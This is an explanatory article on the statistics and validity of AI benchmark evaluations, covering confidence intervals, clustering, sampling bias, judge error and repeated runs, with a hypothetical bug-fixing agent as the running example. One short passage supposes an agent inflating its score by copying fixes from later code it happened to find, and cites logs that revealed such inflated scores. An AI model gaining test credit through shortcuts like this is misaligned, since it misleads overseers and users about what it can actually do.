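# How far AI evaluation results can be trusted: uncertainty, scaffolding, cost and real-world validity

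## What an evaluation score is and what people infer from it

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of tasks and someone counts how many it gets right. Most evaluations of language models use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use them to judge which systems might be dangerous. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

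An evaluation score records how often one system satisfied one scoring rule on one set of tasks. Claims about what the system can do, whether it beats a rival, or what will happen when people use it go beyond that record and need further support. Agreed methods for supporting such claims are only starting to appear. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, was still a first public draft, open for comment until March 31, 2026.

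### From one task to a score

A hypothetical firm wants an AI system to fix bugs in its software. It turns each of 100 old bug reports into a task consisting of the code from before the repair, the text of the report, and tests that a correct repair should pass. In one report, a customer complains that invoices dated February 29 are missing from the monthly totals.

A language model cannot work on this alone, since it only takes in and produces text. It needs a scaffold, the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. The model and the scaffold together form an agent. Here the scaffold first builds a prompt from the bug report, general instructions and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running programs. The model outputs a request to search for the code that adds up invoices. The scaffold runs the search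 in an isolated copy of the firm's software, adds the result to the history, and sends the full history back to the model. The model's next outputs are requests to open a file, change a line, and run the program on a sample invoice. The run produces an error message, which the scaffold sends back, and the model's next output revises the change.

This loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time, money or text. The text limit, called the token budget, is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that the agent may process on a task. An agent can process many more tokens than it writes, because a simple scaffold sends the whole history to the model again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens in thirty steps, and a budget of one million runs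 out during the thirty-second step.

When the loop ends, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. A grader can be a person or another model, but here it is the set of software tests, which the agent has not seen. The task scores 1 if the altered code passes every test and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is called a run. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, call it a trial and its complete record a transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles the grading, while many other writers use the word for the scaffold. In practice the boundaries between these parts are blurry, since some benchmarks come with their own scaffolds and some model providers build tool use into their services.

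With *n* tasks and one run on each, the score is the average of the results, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where each x is 1 or 0. The firm gives two agents, A and B, one run each on the same 100 tasks. A solves 62 and B solves 58. An attempt costs $4 with A and $1 with B. Because both agents faced the same tasks, the firm can also see where their results differ:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
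| A solves | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| A fails | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The agents had the same result on 76 of the tasks. A won 14 of the other 24 and lost 10, which gives it a lead of four.

### What the firm would like to conclude

The firm tested the agents on 100 bugs that its engineers had already repaired, but it would like to conclude more generally that agent A can repair about 62% of its bugs, that A would save its engineers work, and that A is the better of the two agents.

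Inferring an ability from a score already requires assuming that the grader measures that ability. Software tests are deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not establish that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because someone still has to show that the deterministic rule captures that capability. The firm's tests might pass a change that restores the missing invoices but breaks the annual report, or reject a sound repair because it gives a function an unexpected name.

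"Ability" is also vague. It could mean that A can repair a bug in one attempt or in the best of five, and the result may depend on the scaffold and the number of tokens allowed. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate the estimand. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, propose that AI evaluators state their estimands, as guidelines for clinical trials already require. The firm's estimand could be the probability that A, with its present scaffold and at most one million tokens, passes the tests in a single run on a bug drawn at random from the past two years' reports. This wording is clumsy, but it is precise enough for people who disagree to identify what they disagree about.

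Inferring usefulness from a score takes a further step, and often several. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain that runs from score to capability, and from capability both to real-world utility and to safe deployment. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each link is not enough to support the whole chain. Suppose the firm has its benchmark result and also reads a careful study in which engineers with an AI assistant finished their work sooner. The study may have used another agent, on new features instead of bugs, with a person checking every change. Both pieces of evidence can be sound, but the benchmark result still does not support the conclusion about time saved. Reynolds argues that two links join only if they match in the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence bridges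 the difference. He grants that existing theories of validity have room for this requirement, but objects that AI evidence comes from separate studies by separate parties, so nobody checks whether the links join.

Reynolds traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a made-up term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue if first examined after it. Both descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. Benchmark results have the same problem. "A repairs bugs" and "A repairs bugs when the report names the faulty function" may fit all 100 results equally well if the firm kept only its clearest reports, but they imply different results when a report is vague. Testing A on another 900 clear reports would not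 show which description is right.

The ranking seems the safest of the three conclusions because A and B faced the same tasks and tests, but it still depends on which tasks were used. *BenchBrowser* (2026) discusses convergent validity, the agreement expected between different tests of the same ability, which breaks down when two such benchmarks rank the same models differently. The firm may also need to know something other than which is better, since A costs four times as much per attempt.

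### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists worked out a vocabulary for these problems decades ago, mainly for experiments in schools and public programmes. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal validity, which is whether the treatment really made a difference in the particular experiment, from external validity, which is how far the effect generalizes to other populations, settings and variables. They thought that an experiment could not be interpreted without internal validity, and that the question of external validity could never be completely answered. They also noticed that the two often conflict. The firm faces this conflict when it cuts its agents off from the internet, which makes the runs easier to compare but less like the way its engineers work.

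Cook and Campbell expanded the pair to four in 1979, and the version now in general use comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. The chapter begins with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to slight signals that people around him unintentionally gave about when to start and stop. Hans tapped the correct answers, but it was wrong to infer that he could do arithmetic. Shadish and colleagues therefore treat validity as a property of inferences. They warn against attributing it to a design or a method, since one design can support some conclusions and not others. By the same reasoning, "a valid benchmark" is at best shorthand for a benchmark whose scores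 support particular inferences.

| Kind of validity | What the inference is about | The firm's version |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly | Is A's lead of four tasks more than luck? |
| Internal | Whether the treatment caused the difference | Did the choice of agent produce the lead, or did something else differ between the two tests? |
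| Construct | Which general concepts the particular people, settings, treatments and measurements represent | Does passing these tests amount to "repairing bugs", or to "software engineering"? |
| External | Whether the causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measurements | Would A still lead on next year's bugs, or in another firm's code? |

Internal validity in this scheme is about cause and effect. In the opening chapter of the same book, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), the three men define an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened without the treatment. The firm's comparison of A with B fits that definition fairly well, with the choice of agent as the treatment. It is also open to one of the threats Campbell and Stanley listed, a change in the measuring instrument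 or the scorers. If the firm corrected some of its tests between running A and running B, the correction could explain part of the gap.

The causal definition of internal validity fits a single agent's score less well, because there is no treatment and no comparison. Writers on AI have therefore broadened the term. Kirgis and colleagues say a benchmark has internal validity when high-scoring agents are capable and low-scoring agents are not. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, say that their use is broader than the conventional causal one. In AI evaluation, internal validity usually means the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure rather than a fault or shortcut in the test. Shadish and colleagues would classify much of this as construct validity.

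Under the wider usage, construct validity still covers a separate problem. A test can run exactly as its designers intended and measure something narrower than its label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the four kinds of validity to trials of people working with AI, lists this threat as construct underrepresentation. Even if the firm's tests were perfect, its score would be a good measure of bug repair but a poor one of software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build.

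Kirgis and colleagues point out that internal and external validity are hard to tell apart when a token budget stops an agent before it has finished. Suppose A is halfway through a correct repair of the February 29 bug when it reaches one million tokens. The grader runs the tests on half-finished code and records a 0. If the firm claims that A lacks the ability to repair such bugs, the cap threatens internal validity, because the score reflects a limit in the test. The evaluator has not done enough elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and compute. If the claim is only about A with this scaffold and one million tokens, the 0 is correct. The cap is then part of what is being tested, and it becomes a problem of external validity when the firm's engineers use A with a larger budget. Which kind of validity the cap threatens therefore depends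 on the estimand, so the claim has to be written down before the question can be settled.

### Chance error and bias

Errors in a score also differ in how they respond to more data. Chance error arises because the firm happened to collect these 100 bugs and not others, and because an agent that succeeds in one run may fail in the next. It is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it tends to average out. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and its estimand due to chance, shrinks as the number of independent tasks grows. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the part that comes from variation between runs.

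Bias is error in a constant direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose an agent correctly repairs 70% of the firm's bugs, but the tests reject one correct repair in ten and never accept a wrong one. The expected score is 0.9 × 70% = 63%. With 100 tasks, the score might land several points to either side of 63%, and could even reach 70% by luck. With 10,000 tasks, it would almost certainly land within about a point of 63%, which is seven points too low. Getting the same result again does not rule out bias, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can produce reproducible scores while systematically missing part of what it should cover.

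Bias in the tests can change a ranking if it affects one agent more than the other. Suppose agent A correctly repairs 70% of bugs and agent B 65%. If the tests reject a tenth of both agents' correct repairs, the expected scores are 63% and 58.5%, and A still ranks first. If they reject a tenth of A's and none of B's, perhaps because A often renames functions, the expected scores are 63% and 65%. Testing on more tasks would then make the firm more confident in the false conclusion that B is better.

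Sometimes a problem can't be detected from the score. Mukundan and colleagues explain that when two explanations imply the same observations, no quantity of those observations can show which is right. A's 62% could consist entirely of genuine repairs, or of 50% genuine repairs and 12% that A copied from a later version of the code, left by mistake where the agent could find it. Either way, A should pass 62% of any further tasks that the firm prepares in the same way, however many it adds. To tell which explanation is right, the firm needs another kind of evidence, such as logs of what A did in each run. Kirgis and colleagues found examples of both inflated and deflated scores in logs of this kind.

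## The uncertainty of a single score

Agent A passed 62 of the firm's 100 tasks. The uncertainty of that 62% depends on what it is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The firm almost certainly wants to know generalized accuracy, since its engineers have already fixed the 100 old bugs.

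### Why the wider claim needs a wider interval

Suppose the firm knew how often A repairs each bug. A always repairs 42 of the 100 bugs, never repairs 18, and repairs each of the other 40 half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is then 62%, which is 42 plus half of 40. One run per task could still give a score of 58 or 67, but only through luck on the 40 uncertain bugs. The result on each uncertain bug has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error of the score is √(40 × 0.25) / 100, or 3.2 percentage points.

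If the firm uses the same score to estimate generalized accuracy, the choice of bugs is a second source of chance error. Another 100 bugs from its records might include 50 that A always repairs, or only 35. Including this variation raises the standard error to 4.9 points. Many repeated runs on the same bugs would shrink the original standard error towards zero, but the larger one would never fall below 3.7 points, the part that comes from the choice of bugs.

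NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of AI 800-3, shows the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook method of averaging the results and computing one standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose the estimand and asks only that they state it.

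### The standard error of an average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the textbook method for language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, supposes that someone drew the benchmark's questions at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score s̄ then estimates the average over that population, and its standard error is

SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n )

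where sᵢ is the score on question i and n is the number of questions. The part in square brackets is the variance of the scores on single questions. Dividing it by n gives the variance of their average, and the square root turns that back into percentage points. Because n is under the root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

When every question scores 0 or 1, the formula reduces almost exactly to

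SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

For agent A, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of the center. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.5 points, either side of the score, from about 52% to 72%. If the firm repeated the test many times with new bugs, about 95% of the intervals it computed this way would contain A's generalized accuracy. The firm would need about 2,260 bugs to reduce the margin to two points.

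Real benchmarks have margins of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of published models, reports standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points for several models on GPQA Diamond. It measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 80% to 90%.

The pass-rate formula works only for scores of 0 or 1. According to Miller, Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also used it for tasks that award partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. He thinks the report's intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow, because it treated related questions as independent.

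### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the firm's 100 bug reports are 50 pairs, and the two bugs in each pair have the same cause, so A repairs either both or neither. A has then repaired 31 of 50 independent pairs. The score is still 62%, but the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or 6.9 points, and the interval widens to about 49% to 75%.

Few groups of questions are as closely tied as that. Miller handles the cases in between with a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys of people from the same school or village:

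SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If A tends to pass or fail related questions together, the two brackets usually have the same sign, so their product is usually positive and the standard error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to its ordinary value. In the firm's case, the sum exactly doubles the variance, which again gives 6.9 points.

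Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes translations of each school mathematics problem in several languages. The last column below gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise. It is calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

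| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise because it has an average of 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has three or four.

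Many evaluators calculate a score's confidence interval with a bootstrap instead of a formula. The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful when the data have several layers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for text samples from a group of people. The cluster bootstrap redraws people and keeps all the texts each one wrote. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws texts within each person, which makes it more conservative.

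Resampling at the wrong level can make a confidence interval far too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary computer applications, warns that resampling only individual runs misses the variation in how hard the scenarios are. It recommends resampling scenarios first, then environment settings, then runs, separately within each application. The resulting interval covers new scenarios in the same applications, but not new applications.

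### Small benchmarks

Suppose the firm also has 30 simple bugs, and A repairs all of them. The pass-rate formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This is too narrow, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% would repair all 30 about one time in five. The bootstrap has the same problem, since every sample it draws from the 30 results contains only successes. With 29 repairs out of 30, the formula gives an interval from 90% to 103%.

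The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both faults. It contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the score. A candidate rate p is included if the score is within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), is computed from p instead of from the score. If A's true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 5.5 points and a perfect score would be 1.8 standard errors away, so 90% is included. At 85% the distance is 2.3 standard errors, so 85% is excluded. The boundary is 88.6%, so the interval is about 89% to 100%.

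A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate before seeing results, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 30 successes in 30 attempts produce a 95% credible interval from 88.8% to 99.9%. Given the prior and the statistical model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval in the same way.

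Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Position*, a paper that argues against using the central limit theorem on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with smaller samples, and also with the bootstrap. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, sometimes called exact, was wider than necessary. For a single pass rate, the paper recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval.

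When questions were grouped, intervals based on either ordinary or clustered standard errors missed the true score too often in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept its stated coverage at every sample size. This test favored the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the distributions the model assumed. Bowyer and colleagues partly checked for this by simulating systems that were mostly very good or mostly very bad while leaving the prior flat. The Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the standard ones.

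Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems. He recommends the central limit theorem for benchmarks with many questions, and they accept that it works with thousands. For A's 62 of 100, the standard interval is 52.5% to 71.5% and the Wilson interval is 52.2% to 70.9%, a difference too small to change any decision. The choice matters when the sample is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%. Both situations are common, and samples are often small because questions that need expert writers are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading benchmark of 510 documents whose labels cost an estimated $2 million, and FrontierMath, which at the time had about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Reporting results by category also produces small samples, even from a large benchmark.

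### Mixed and hierarchical models

The methods described so far use only the average score, or the scores and their groups. A statistical model of the individual answers can use more information from the results. Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, which biologists and social scientists have long used for repeated measurements.

A simple version converts probabilities into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 27% becomes −1. On this scale, an evaluator can add and subtract effects without producing a probability above 100%. The log-odds that a system passes a question equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. Each system has its own ability, which statisticians call a fixed effect. The difficulties are random effects, meaning that the model treats them as draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread it estimates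 from the data. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects.

Software then finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Suppose it estimates an ability of 0.8 for agent A and a standard deviation of 2 for the bugs' difficulties. A then has a 69% chance of success on a bug of average difficulty, 94% on one that is a standard deviation easier and 23% on one that is a standard deviation harder. Generalized accuracy is the average chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties, including those of bugs not in the benchmark, which is 62% in this example.

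NIST tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Within BIG-Bench Hard, for example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Anyone who wants a more precise score therefore has more reason to add questions on the table task and to repeat attempts on the logic task.

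The difficulty estimates can also expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests this may be because different things are hard for people and models, because the ratings are inaccurate even for people, or both.

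A hierarchical model extends the idea to data with several layers, such as runs within tasks and tasks within categories. It estimates each category partly from its own results and partly from the rest. Suppose A repairs all four of the firm's billing bugs (100%) and 30 of its 40 display bugs (75%). If the model gives the pattern across all categories as much weight as ten extra bugs at the overall rate of 62%, the estimates become (4 + 6.2) / (4 + 10) = 73% for billing and (30 + 6.2) / (40 + 10) = 72% for display. The billing estimate moves much further from its raw rate because it is based on only four results.

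*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two models and three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference between the models ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points. The paper says this leads to the wrong conclusion, that the models do not differ, and shows how a hierarchical model can reduce the noise from the small task. But the bootstrap result was not really a mistake, because an interval that includes zero means only that the data cannot rule out zero difference. The hierarchical model did better partly because it let the evaluator supply prior information about performance on the tasks.

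*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) made a broader comparison of four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical Bayesian model. It used question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, on which it also tested the effect of scarce data. Simple confidence intervals and the item bootstrap ignored the hierarchical structure of the data and gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for this structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning improved performance was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

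Hierarchical models are worth considering for small agent benchmarks because they give more stable estimates, but stability is weaker evidence than accuracy. Pulling every category towards a common average makes the estimates steadier even when the categories have little in common. The simple mixed model has a similar weakness, because it assigns each question a single difficulty for all systems. If agent A is good at date errors and poor at display errors while agent B is the reverse, no single ranking of difficulty fits both. The assumption that question difficulty follows a bell-shaped distribution can also be wrong, for instance when most questions are either trivial or nearly impossible. NIST says that mixed models improve precision when they are well specified, and that they provide some means of checking their own assumptions. An evaluator who skips those checks may end up with an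 interval that is narrow only because the assumptions are false.

### Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample

All the intervals for generalized accuracy depend on treating the questions as random draws from a population, but benchmark developers seldom choose them that way. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks, including 7.0% that used it exclusively. Others relied on data that was easy to obtain, 12.3% entirely and 27.0% in part.

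The sample can differ greatly from the population. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of benchmarks in general, goes further and argues that a benchmark score rarely gives a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks.

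Even a small amount of selection in the benchmark's tasks can make a confidence interval miss the true rate too often. Suppose half the firm's bugs have clear reports and half have vague ones, and A repairs 70% of the clearly reported bugs and 40% of the others. Its true rate is 55%. If bugs with clear reports are twice as likely to get into the benchmark, A's expected score is 60%. With 100 tasks, a nominal 95% interval is so wide that it would still contain the true 55% a little over 80% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the narrower interval would contain it only about 10% of the time.

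*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) ran an experiment on model responses that people had accepted or rejected. It selected rejected responses at about twice the rate of accepted ones, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation between selection and rejection was only 0.029, yet the bias was as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng summarized the general problem in 2018: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Since nobody can detect the selection from the sampled labels alone, the paper recommends probability sampling, in which every item has a known chance of selection.

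The firm could do this easily, since it has a list of every bug from the past two years and a computer can pick 100 at random. No such list exists for all possible reasoning problems, but designers of general benchmarks can define a range of tasks and sample within it, as Bean and colleagues recommend. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify how they selected their problems and, if they did not use probability sampling, discuss how far their conclusions generalize.

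For the many benchmarks that already exist, the interval can still be defended in two ways. One is to limit the claim to benchmark accuracy, which requires no assumption about where the questions came from. The other is to treat Miller's population as the questions that the same authors might have produced by the same process. The interval then shows how much the score could have changed with a different batch of questions. This is narrower than most readers want, but still useful. If chance alone could move a score by ten points, the firm should not rely on a difference of four. The objection refutes the claim that the interval covers all the uncertainty about real-world performance, but it does not justify omitting the interval, since chance error exists whether or not the sample is also biased.

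### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Writers on evaluation often cite the review by Bean and colleagues for the finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran statistical tests. The review puts it this way in its recommendations, but its results section says more broadly that 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results." *EvalSafetyGap* repeats the broader wording.

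The figure covers academic papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it predates the current generation of models. The reviewers also agreed only moderately. Two people coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement across all the categorical questions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 84% of papers without a test gave readers no reported test or error estimate with which to judge the comparisons, though the differences they reported may still be real.

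Error bars have become more common since then, but they are hard to read. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error on each side of the score, often without a label. Under the normal approximation, such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. For agent A, the bar would run from 57% to 67%, half the width of the 95% interval. The only report Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals was from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

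Some published intervals also address only the narrower of the two questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, whose error estimates cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. OpenAI uses the same method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and notes that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals." These intervals are reasonable for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for generalized accuracy, which most readers will assume they describe.

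Messing's main concern is error from the grader. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge answers, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the firm replaced its software tests with one such judge, and that the choice of judge typically moves the score by four points. With 100 tasks, the standard error would rise from 4.9 points to √(4.9² + 4²) = 6.3 points. With 10,000 tasks, the usual formula gives 0.5 points, but the true figure is still 4.0, because adding tasks doesn't average out the choice of judge. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included the judge, the wording of the prompt and similar choices, so the corrected errors were roughly two to three times as large.

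In the safety application, which had 141 items, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items added another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so it needs no judge. On it, differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance and prompt wording only 2.7%. The correction of two to three times therefore applies only to evaluations with subjective grading, and the firm should not apply it to A's 4.9 points because it grades with software tests.

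The corrected errors also apply to a broader estimand, one that includes judges and prompts the evaluator could have used but did not. Messing acknowledges that they are too conservative for someone who cares only about one fixed panel of judges, in which case nominal 95% intervals contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time. The choice of estimand also affects his reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The published intervals reflect only reruns of those 89 tasks, and on a leaderboard of 17 models they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of adjacent models. When Messing allows for other tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

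## Repeated runs and comparisons between two systems

An agent run twice on the same benchmark will usually get two different scores. Agent A's score would vary because it repairs 40 of the bugs only half the time. The firm can run the test several times and average the results, but how much that helps depends on the agent and the benchmark.

### What repetition buys

Let p be the agent's chance of passing a particular question. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score is

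Var(score) = [ Var(p) + (average of p(1 − p)) / K ] / n

The first part of the variance comes from differences between questions, and the second from differences between answers to the same question. Repeated runs shrink only the second part. For agent A, the first part is 0.136 and the second is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Five runs per bug would lower agent A's standard error from 4.9 points to 3.9, close to the 3.7 points that would remain however many runs were added.

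Miller works out the case in which every success rate p from 0% to 100% is equally common among the questions. Var(p) is then 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so using K answers per question multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, which would make the standard error 42% smaller.

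Measured gains from repeated runs can be much smaller. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeated runs had little variation to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. The models gave single answers with fairly low randomness, so repeated runs may help more with agents on long tasks.

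Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of mistakenly treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on the same 99. For new problems, the evaluator should average the runs on each problem, then compute the standard error across the 99 averages.

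Whether to pay for more runs or more tasks depends on their prices. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

R* = √( [average of p(1 − p) / Var(p)] × [cost of a task / cost of a run] )

If the firm spends $100 preparing each bug and $4 on each attempt by A, R* is √(0.10 / 0.136 × 25), or about four. If old bugs were free to prepare, the firm would do best to attempt as many different ones as possible, once each, except that it needs at least two runs on some of them to estimate the two parts of the variance.

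### Why temperature zero is a poor remedy

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's probabilities, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore a simple way to try to remove the variation between answers.

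Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, it always passes the questions where that chance was above 50% and always fails those where it was below. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one answer at temperature 1. The evaluator has therefore not reduced the total variance, and can no longer do so by repeating questions.

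Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 100%, it averages 67% at temperature 1. Three quarters of those chances are above 50%, so it scores 75% at temperature 0. For questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the noise without altering the model. This method does not work for agents, because their success depends on thousands of tokens and on the results of their actions.

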